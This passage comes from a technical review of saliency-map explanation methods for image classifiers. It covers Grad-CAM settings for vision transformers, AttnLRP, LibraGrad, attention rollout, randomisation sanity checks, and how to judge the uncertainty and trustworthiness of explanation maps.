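The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam reads the first of these. The choice of block matters too, because attention mixes information between tokens in each block. In a late block, the token for a patch of sky may contain a lot of information about the dog below it.

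Next come the weights. If $F_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of token $i$, the user can average the gradient over the patch tokens, as in a CNN, or take it at the class token alone:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{ik}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{\text{class},k}}$$

With either formula for $\alpha_k$, the map's value at patch $i$ is $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_kF_{ik})$. The formulas differ most after the last attention step, where the patch tokens can no longer influence the class score, so their gradients are zero. The first formula then gives a blank map, while the second shows patch features that the classifier doesn't use. Networks that average their patch tokens instead of using a class token don't have this problem.

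The gradient target can be the class score, its softmax probability, a difference between two scores or, for models that match images with text, a similarity score. Wall and colleagues describe a segmentation method, CLIP-ES, that differentiates the softmax probability so that competing labels also influence the weights.

For arrays with separate heads, the user can add the heads before applying the ReLU, or apply the ReLU to each head and then add. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −2 to patch A, and 2 and 0 to patch B. Adding first gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, so B ranks higher. Applying the ReLU first gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, so A ranks higher.

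Finally, the program removes the class token, arranges the 196 scores in 14 rows of 14 and enlarges the grid. Some networks have other tokens to remove, such as DeiT's distillation token. If the program drops the last token instead of the first, every patch score moves one cell to the right, and the error is hard to see in a smooth heatmap.

### Variation that sampling doesn't reach

Wall and colleagues drew the alternative maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. They used both kinds of weights for all six arrays and added the raw attention weights, giving 13 maps per block and 156 in all. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the expected map. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. The network, photograph and class were the same throughout,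 so these differences came from the choice of map. However, this is one image judged by eye, so it doesn't show which choice is best or how often the maps conflict.

Adding noise to the image or retraining the model would not reveal this kind of variation. In the example with two heads, suppose noise in the image changes each contribution by at most 0.2. In every noisy copy, a user who adds the heads first will find B ahead of A, while a user who applies the ReLU first will find A ahead of B. Both could report a stable ranking with a small spread. Repeating the procedure with dropout or an ensemble wouldn't reveal the difference either, if each user kept their own formula.

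The sensible response is to pick two or three settings that can be justified before seeing any maps, compute the map under each, and report how well they agree, for instance as a rank correlation. This figure should be reported separately from the spread under noise or retraining. Picking a setting after seeing the maps is worse than picking one arbitrarily, because one of the 156 maps will probably match the object closely.

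### What published papers leave out

To see how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept the roughly 550 papers available from the main computer-vision conferences' open archive, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. They read through these and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

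| Basis given for the transformer version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| An explicit justification, or an earlier transformer version that the paper follows | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier transformer version, without saying whether the paper follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| No source | 13 | 7% |

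These counts are based on citations, which are only a rough guide to missing settings. A paper in the first row may still name its layer in the text, and its published code may supply all the missing settings. The COSE study by Daroya and colleagues is in the first row, so its citations alone don't identify which version of Grad-CAM produced its transformer scores. The selection also leaves out most medical journals, where heatmaps often matter more.

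The audit gives detail on individual choices only for the 13 papers that introduced their own version. Of these papers, which should be the best documented, five don't identify the exact array and five don't fully state how they combine heads, tokens or layers. Three are unclear about the class token and two about the gradient target.

In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmap was only an illustration. In another 23, the method itself used the heatmap, for example to propose an object's outline, so an unstated setting in those papers could change the results as well as the picture.

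### Why raw gradients are unbalanced in a transformer

Avoiding Grad-CAM and differentiating all the way to the pixels removes some of these choices, but transformers distort gradients in ways that CNNs with ReLU units don't. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, explain the distortion with a bookkeeping test. Multiply every input and every bias (the constants that layers add) by its own gradient, and the products should sum to the output:

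$$S_c=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_j}$$

A CNN built from convolutions, ReLU units and pooling passes this test everywhere except at the kinks, because it is exactly linear around each image. Multiplication and division fail it. With inputs 3 and 4, $x_1x_2$ outputs 12, but each input's score is 12, so the total is 24. With the same inputs, $x_1/x_2$ outputs 0.75, but the scores are 0.75 and −0.75, so the total is 0.

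Layer normalisation contains a division:

$$\text{LN}(x)_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of one token's features, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Doubling all the features doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the result hardly changes. The standard ViT normalises the class token just before the final linear layer. The Input×Gradient scores of the token's 768 features, computed immediately before that normalisation, therefore add up to almost exactly zero, although the whole decision depends on those features.

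Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. The softmax also saturates. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own input is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when $a$ is 0.99. The gradient through the weights is therefore weakest where attention is concentrated on one token. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations.

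Residual connections, or skip connections, conserve total attribution on their own. But they add an undistorted signal to a distorted one, so the map gives the two paths the wrong relative weight. This happens twice in every block.

The map can jump at patch borders even where the photograph is smooth. The first layer applies the same weights to each patch separately, so neighbouring pixels on either side of a border get their gradients from different tokens. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also observed strong noise from shattered gradients in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models.

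### Attention rollout

One way round the problem is to ignore gradients and follow the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into $\bar A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual path, and multiplies the results over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

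The class token's row of $R$ gives one score per patch. If attention were even in all 12 layers, the identity's share would shrink to $1/2^{12}$ and the map would be flat.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. Their six-layer model predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and they measured each word's importance by blanking it out. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these importance scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment task with a larger pretrained model, they compared rollout and raw attention with input gradients instead, and both correlations were close to 0.1.

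Rollout's advantage over raw attention didn't carry over to images in tests by Mehri and colleagues. They removed patches from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, most important first, and scored each ordering by how much ViT-B's accuracy fell, so a higher score is better. Raw attention scored 44.6, rollout 35.4 and a random order 26.5.

Rollout also gives the same map for every class, so the variance of its maps over contrast classes is zero by construction and doesn't measure how clearly the network separates those classes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout as a direct record of how information reaches the class token, and doesn't apply it to Swin. The rollout formula leaves out the values and the small networks between attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout as a description of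 propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers. Achtibat and colleagues kept LRP's usual rule for linear layers and derived new ones for passing relevance, a share of the class score, back through attention. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, relevance passes back as

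$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_jR_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

A softmax with inputs 2 and 0 has outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives $2\times(1-0.88)=0.24$ and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 is assigned to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output isn't due to the inputs.

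For a product, the method gives each factor half of the relevance. For vision transformers, it also applies the γ-rule to the linear layers to reduce noise by favouring positive contributions. In the reported tests, its maps were more faithful than those of competing methods on both language models and vision transformers, and producing one took about as much computation as one backward pass.

The halving rule makes the map depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ for inputs 2, 3 and 4. The rule divides the output of 24 into relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. In both cases, setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24. The two orders also gave different maps of handwritten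 digits in a small network with linear attention, which allows either order. The order is therefore one of the settings to specify for networks with linear attention, such as EfficientViT.

You et al. also compared AttnLRP with the older rule from *XAI for Transformers*, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. On two sets of film reviews, the older rule agreed better with the effect of removing each word, particularly when applied in middle and late layers. AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests. The better rule may therefore depend on the test, and the evidence on removal comes from text, not images. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules for transformers also ignore the position encoding, so some relevance is lost.

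### Balancing the gradients

LibraGrad leaves the network's predictions alone and changes only the backward pass. In the formulas below, the program treats anything in square brackets as a constant when it differentiates:

$$\big[\text{softmax}(QK^\top)\big]V,\qquad \frac{x-\mu}{\big[\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\,\big]},\qquad x\odot\big[\text{gate}(x)\big]$$

The third covers activation functions such as GELU, which multiply a value by a gate that depends on the value itself. Where the network multiplies two full branches together, each branch gets half its usual gradient. In the division example, the scores become 0.75 and 0, which sum to the output. The drawback is that a patch gets no credit for directing attention towards other patches.

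Mehri and colleagues tested the rules on seven transformers: the small EVA2-S and large or very large versions of six other designs. The table gives averages for the deletion score described above and for agreement with object outlines on 5,000 images. Higher is better in both columns. FullGrad+ adds up Input×Gradient scores from every layer, including those of the biases.

| Map | Deletion score | Agreement with outlines |
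|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Attention rollout (six networks) | 31.3 | 42.6 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Input×Gradient with LibraGrad | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.2 | 67.9 |

LibraGrad's gains are large but not universal, although Mehri and colleagues describe them that way. For example, it lowered the deletion score of Input×Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6 on a set of medical X-rays. On DeiT3, it lowered a Grad-CAM variant's agreement with outlines from 60.3 to 46.7.

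Applying only some of the rules can undo most of the benefit. On the network EVA2-S, FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 71.7 with all the rules and 48.0 with none. Without the rule for layer normalisation, the score fell to 49.9, but dropping the attention rule as well raised it to 61.2. So correcting attention but not normalisation was worse than correcting neither. The method also improved maps of MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, which supports the view that attention isn't the only cause of the problem.

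Integrated Gradients is not a safe substitute. Its attributions should sum to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline, but with 50 steps the sum was off by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for Input×Gradient. Checking this sum takes one line of code. None of these tests measured stability or involved retraining the networks, so it is still unknown whether balanced gradients reduce explanation uncertainty.

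### Filtering attention maps

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep rollout but remove its weak scores. Their method, RFEM, multiplies the attention matrices of each head $h$ separately through the layers, turns each result into ones and zeros with a threshold, and adds up the heads:

$$\hat A_h=\prod_l\big(A_h^{(l)}+I\big),\qquad M=\sum_h\max(\hat A_h)\;\mathbf 1\big[\hat A_h\ge\mu_h+K\sigma_h\big]$$

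Here $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in $\hat A_h$. The map uses the class token's row. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, so the map depends on the class.

RFEM and RFEM-Class were both tested on ViT-B/16. A test on 5,000 ImageNet images compared the effect of removing the least important patches first with that of removing the most important first. AttnLRP had the largest difference, 8.69, followed by RFEM-Class with 8.33 and RFEM with 8.05, while a random map scored 0.02. RFEM-Class came first on two collections that include records of where people looked or pointed, one of photographs of Mexican buildings and the other of everyday scenes. Its maps also matched those records well, but this is evidence that people find the maps natural, not that the network used those regions. RFEM took 0.012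 seconds per image and AttnLRP took 0.09.

RFEM also had the best stability score. The largest change in the map per unit of change in the image was 1.76 on the buildings, compared with 2.34 for rollout and 6.11 for AttnLRP. This measure doesn't divide by the size of the map, so it may favour maps that are mostly empty.

The threshold causes a bigger problem for anyone estimating uncertainty. Suppose it is 0.010 for some head. A patch whose attention score averages 0.010 over noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.001, will exceed the threshold in about half of them, so its filtered value (0 or 1) has a standard deviation of 0.5. Another patch, with an average of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.002, varies twice as much before filtering, but its scores stay above the threshold, so its filtered value hardly varies. The variance should therefore be calculated from the scores before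 thresholding. On the buildings, values of $K$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while higher values discarded useful regions.

Multiplying head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next is also somewhat arbitrary, because the numbering of heads has no meaning. Renumbering the heads within a layer, and reordering the weights applied to their outputs to match, leaves the classifier unchanged but can change the RFEM map. Two retrained networks could therefore have different maps only because their heads are numbered differently.

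Papers differ even on which of these methods have visible flaws. Achtibat and colleagues criticise rollout for checkerboard patterns, while Ayyar and colleagues find a checkerboard in the maps from AttnLRP.

### Settings to record

Wall and colleagues ask authors to state the array, the gradient target, the handling of tokens, the way they combined scores and the reconstruction of the grid. The other methods add a few more items. Someone else can recompute a ViT map from the following:

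- the trained weights, the software and its version, and whether the classifier reads a class token or an average of the patches
- the block and the exact array within it, including whether it comes before or after normalisation
- the class and the quantity differentiated, such as a score, a probability or a difference of scores
- whether the weights come from the class token or from the patch average
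- how heads and layers were combined, whether any ReLU came before or after that step, and how the residual path entered
- every changed rule in the backward pass, with constants such as $\gamma$, and any threshold such as $K$
- the tokens removed, the size of the grid, the method of enlargement and any rescaling or capping of the scores

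## Checking that the uncertainty estimate responds to the model

A saliency map can have fully documented settings and a tiny spread across an ensemble, yet depend very little on what the networks learned. In the extreme case, an edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, so its spread across any ensemble would be zero. To identify such maps, randomisation tests destroy what a network has learned and measure whether the map changes.

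### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2018. In the weight test, the user computes a map, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and recomputes the map for the same image and class. The user then randomises the earlier layers too, working back towards the input until every layer is random. In the label test, the user shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. In both tests, the new map should differ clearly from the original.

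"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 steps, and also tested smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly responded to the weights of the higher layers. For one bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights were almost indistinguishable.

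For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, but SSIM stayed fairly high. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the high SSIM to the factor $x-x'$, the difference between the image and the baseline, which copies the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Without this factor, the SSIM between maps from the original and randomized models was only about half as high.

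Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured Max-Sensitivity during the scrambling, averaged over ten images. For Integrated Gradients, it started at 0.29, peaked at 0.45, and ended at 0.32 when every layer was random. The map was almost as stable for the fully randomized network as for the trained one, so a low Max-Sensitivity is not evidence that a map reflects training.

### Extending the tests to the spread

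In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) apply both tests to the spread of a set of maps. They argue that the spread should reflect how correct an explanation is, so it should grow as the network loses information. It should therefore increase as more layers are randomized, and be larger after training on random labels than on true ones. They randomize layers starting from the input, whereas Adebayo and colleagues started from the output.

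The CIFAR-10 experiment used a small CNN trained with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps from true labels and the maps from random labels.

| Map | SSIM of the mean | SSIM of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that both methods pass, but SSIM cannot show whether a spread grew or shrank. If every score in a spread map doubles, each of the two factors in the SSIM formula becomes $2\cdot2/(1+2^2)=0.8$, ignoring the small constants, so the SSIM is 0.64. If every score halves, each factor is $2\cdot\tfrac12/(1+\tfrac14)=0.8$, and the SSIM is again 0.64.

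The SSIM of 0.894 for Integrated Gradients suggests that its spread map hardly changed, but the value could be high just because the maps are faint. For scores between 0 and 1, the constants in the SSIM formula are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. With these constants, two unrelated spread maps whose scores have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 would have an SSIM of 0.82.

The weight test contradicts the stated expectation more directly. As more layers became random, the mean and spread maps for Integrated Gradients both went almost blank. The shrinking spread should count as a failure, but Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye count it as a pass because the maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps became noisier, and their spread looked larger after training on random labels, which does fit the expectation.

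The map may be blank only because the random weights are small. Suppose a pixel acts through 100 hidden units, each contributing 0.01 to its gradient, and dropout switches off half the units. The gradient is 1 and, by the dropout formula given earlier, its standard deviation is 0.1. If scrambling leaves contributions of 0.001 with random signs, the gradient is typically about 0.01, and so is its standard deviation. The absolute spread has fallen to a tenth, but the spread relative to the gradient has risen from 0.1 to about 1. A test of the spread therefore has to remove the overall scale of the maps.

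For California house prices, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compared the spreads directly, which is the right comparison for their question. The table shows which combinations passed.

| Source of the samples | Weight test, Guided Backpropagation | Weight test, LIME | Label test, Guided Backpropagation | Label test, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
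| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |

With Flipout, the spread consistently fell as more layers became random. Only the ensemble passed every test, although the paper concludes that dropout always passes too. The ensemble result comes from a tiny network with eight inputs, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used only dropout, so the ensemble may not do as well on images.

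### Why a low spread may say little about the networks

The low spread that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found for Guided Backpropagation could come from a weak dependence on the weights, and theory gives a reason to suspect this. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for a CNN with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image. A filter is active only if it partly matches the image patch, so the active filters all have a component in the patch's direction. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters using only positive coefficients, so their differences average out and the patch remains. The plain gradient uses coefficients of both signs, so it gives random noise.

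Two random networks of this kind would therefore agree. If all the weights are independent and normally distributed, the expected cosine similarity between the two networks' Guided Backpropagation maps of one patch is approximately

$$\frac{N}{N+\pi^2p-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of filters and $p$ the number of values in the patch. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. For a 3 by 3 colour patch, $p$ is 27, which gives a similarity of 0.19 with 64 filters and 0.79 with 1,000. For the plain gradient it is 0 with any number of filters. The same formula gives only 0.09 for eight units and eight inputs, so the housing network was a poor place to look for the problem.

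In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended the proof to a wider class of random weights and to several other methods, including a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. They interpret these maps as showing which input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is.

Guided Backpropagation can also hide disagreement between trained networks. Suppose snow counts against "husky" in two networks, and the backward signal at the snow unit is −1 in one and −3 in the other. The plain gradient preserves this difference, but Guided Backpropagation replaces both signals with zero, so that unit adds no spread between the two saliency maps.

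The evidence conflicts on how weak the dependence is in practice. When Nie and colleagues changed the class to be explained for a trained VGG-16 and a picture of a tabby cat, the plain gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that scrambling the last layer of VGG-16 left the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged. But they also confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept these maps identical when early layers were scrambled, so the 2018 results overstated the problem.

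In other results, Guided Backpropagation responds clearly to the model. In Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's CIFAR-10 experiment, scrambling the weights reduced the SSIM of the mean Guided Backpropagation map to about 0.1, and random labels changed this map more than they changed the Integrated Gradients map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on pictures that each combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the fine-tuned network and both objects for a random network.

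Most of these findings could be explained if Guided Backpropagation depends strongly on early layers and weakly on late ones, since Sixt and colleagues started scrambling at the output, whereas Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye started at the input. This explanation fits the results for pictures with two objects less well, because choosing between objects presumably requires late layers. Weak dependence on late layers would be a serious problem for an ensemble, because those layers combine the evidence for each class. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not compare their CIFAR-10 ensembles with scrambled ones, so it is unknown how much of the low spread was due to training.

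### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images can decide the result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and the two maps will then look alike even if the method depends fully on the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they usually have one central object.

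They propose repeating the test on tasks designed so that the correct map is known and differs from a random network's map. In one task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, pictures contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on both tasks. This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the model, but a few example maps judged by eye are too little evidence to conclude that it usually does.

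*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that although Guided Backpropagation does badly in the weight test, it clearly beat the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients in a faithfulness test on 1,000 ImageNet images. The faithfulness test replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell.

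They argue that the weight test can mislead, partly because SSIM gives a map of independent random pixels nearly the lowest possible similarity to any other map. A noisy gradient map therefore appears to respond strongly to scrambling the weights, and the test cannot distinguish a real response from noise.

Scrambling from the output side also leaves much of the network intact. In a ResNet-34, randomising a late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connections bypass that layer. A faithful map should then stay partly the same. In networks without skip connections, regions with large activations still tend to dominate. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of activations is at least five times as large as another group with the same number of activations, the smaller ones have at most about a 6 per cent chance of contributing more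 to a randomly weighted unit.

They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not use it to rank the methods whose maps do. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed Guided Backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the sanity check. Given the later evidence, it is more accurate to say that Guided Backpropagation depends weakly on late layers than that it is independent of the model.

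### Smooth and efficient versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The smooth version averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, once before scrambling and once after, and compares the two averages. It also starts scrambling from the input side. Results changed little beyond 50 copies. With this averaging, gradient maps appeared less sensitive to scrambling, as expected from the noise argument, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the differences.

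The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi=-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The result is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has been scrambled:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{scrambled})-\xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}$$

If 70 per cent of the original scores are in one of four bins and 10 per cent are in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If scrambling spreads the scores evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47. Comparing entropies avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are in the image, so a bright area could move from the dog to the sky without changing $q$.

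In the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every task. All of them changed to some degree, so all passed when the test was scored as pass or fail.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1 by checking whether their results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of task and saliency methods, the efficient version scored highest in nine and the smooth version in seven, but scores ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74 and many differences were within the margin of error. The repairs are modest improvements, and they test single maps, not the spread of a set of maps.

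### A check for the spread

A usable check needs a measure of spread that ignores the overall strength of the maps and shows the direction of change. The average correlation between pairs of maps provides one:

$$U=1-\bar r,\qquad \bar r=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{s<t}\operatorname{corr}\big(M^{(s)},M^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of networks, and each correlation is computed across the pixels of two maps of the same image. If every map is shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to length one, the variance across the maps, summed over pixels, is exactly $(1-1/T)\,U$. So $U$ measures the total spread with differences in scale removed. It is 0 when the maps have identical patterns and about 1 when they are unrelated.

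The check has four steps:

1. Train at least five networks from different starting weights. For each of about 100 test images, compute one map per network for the same class, keep the signs of the scores, and calculate $U$.
2. Replace every weight in every network with fresh random values, drawn separately for each network, and recalculate $U$ on the same images.
3. Train the same number of networks on shuffled labels until they fit the training set about as well as the originals, and calculate $U$ again.
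4. For each image, subtract the original $U$ from the two new values, and average the differences over the images.

Both differences should be positive. Separately scrambled networks share only their architecture and the image, so any agreement left between their maps cannot come from training. The spread passes the check only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for each average difference lies entirely above zero. All the images share the same few networks, so step 2 is worth repeating with new random weights, which requires no training.

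The spread can rise when the networks are scrambled and still be uninformative, so the agreement between scrambled networks needs a limit too. Suppose $\bar r$ is 0.9 for the trained networks and 0.8 for the scrambled ones. The spread doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but eight-ninths of the original agreement remains without any training. A reasonable rule is to treat a low spread as uninformative if $\bar r$ for the scrambled networks is more than half its value for the trained ones. The one-half cut-off is a convention, so the user should fix it before computing the maps. If the images contain a single central object, the user should repeat the check on pictures that combine two objects, as Yona and Greenfeld did, before attributing the result to the saliency method.

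$U$ has less room to rise when the maps are already noisy. Woerl and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 for plain gradients across 30 retrained ResNet-18s. This corresponds to a $U$ of roughly 0.77, so $U$ can rise by only about 0.23. A small rise in this case is not a failure if $U$ gets close to 1.

Dropout needs a different reference value because all the samples come from one network and share its scrambled weights. If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the units' contributions are random, $U$ is about equal to the dropout rate. With half the units off, a value of 0.5 after scrambling would therefore be expected and would not show that the map ignores the model.

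The correlation is undefined for blank maps. The user should report how many there are, because leaving them out could make a failure like the one for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 look like a pass.

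## Whether a low-uncertainty map can be trusted

A stable map can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. The argument that a stable map is more likely to be right also assumes that if noise or retraining changes a map, some of its versions must be wrong. However, several different maps can all be right if they describe different models.

### What the spread leaves out

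Let $m_i$ be the true importance of pixel $i$, for instance the fall in the class score when a specified grey value replaces it, and let $M_i$ be the pixel's score in one sampled map. The expected squared error of that score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(M_i-m_i)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[M_i]-m_i\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(M_i)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. We can estimate the variance by sampling maps, but estimating the bias requires knowing $m_i$, which more samples don't provide.

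Suppose the true importance of a pixel is 0.2. One method gives it scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80, and another gives 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The second method's variance is 500 times as large (0.02 against 0.00004), but its mean squared error is about one-eighteenth as large (0.02 against 0.36). Averaging independent samples would reduce the second method's error further and leave the first method's almost unchanged.

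*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes a smoothing method, MeTFA, that discards the most extreme sampled scores at each pixel and averages the rest. The paper proves that the variance of the smoothed map shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, at least as fast as SmoothGrad's, and presents this as a sign of correctness. However, the smoothed map converges to the median of the sampled maps, so it will score a pixel too high if most of the sampled maps do.

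Instability is stronger evidence against a map than stability is for it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* measures infidelity as the average squared difference between the score change a map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. It proves that if a map is much more sensitive to small input changes than the model is, infidelity must be high somewhere near the image. Intuitively, if the model behaves the same way at two neighbouring inputs, two very different maps can't both describe it well. When the map is no more sensitive than the model, this result doesn't limit how good or bad the map can be.

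Faithfulness and stability can also conflict. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats them as goals that every explanation method has to balance, and notes that many faithfulness measures amount to matching the gradient. For the score $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient is (1, 0) when $x_1 > x_2$ and (0, 1) when $x_1 < x_2$. A map that stays the same in both cases can do no better than (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away from both gradients.

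Some proposed measures reward stability even when the map is empty. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) scores robustness ($R$) and fidelity ($F$) separately, then combines them in a trust score, $T=\alpha R+\beta F$, with weights that sum to 1. $R$ is one minus the average divergence between the original and perturbed explanations, after each is scaled to sum to 1. To handle explanations that are zero everywhere, the framework adds $10^{-10}$ to every score before scaling. An explanation that is blank both before and after the perturbation therefore becomes uniform in both cases, so $R$ is 1. With equal weights, its trust score is at least 0.5 even if its fidelity is zero.

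*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes measuring the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model's behaviour, such as its internal representations. This avoids penalising a map for changing when the model's behaviour does. But a constant map still gets a perfect score because it never changes.

### Maps that differ because the models differ

The squared-error formula assumes that all the sampled maps have the same true answer. The networks in an ensemble are different functions, so each network $s$ has its own true importance $m_i^{(s)}$, and the average squared error is

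$$\mathbb E_s\big[(M_i^{(s)}-m_i^{(s)})^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E_s[M_i^{(s)}-m_i^{(s)}]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}_s\big(M_i^{(s)}-m_i^{(s)}\big)$$

The variance here is of the errors, not the maps. In the earlier retraining example, the two linear models have pixel weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Both gradient maps are exactly right, although each pixel's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the two. The average map, (0.45, 0.55), is wrong by 0.25 at each pixel for both models.

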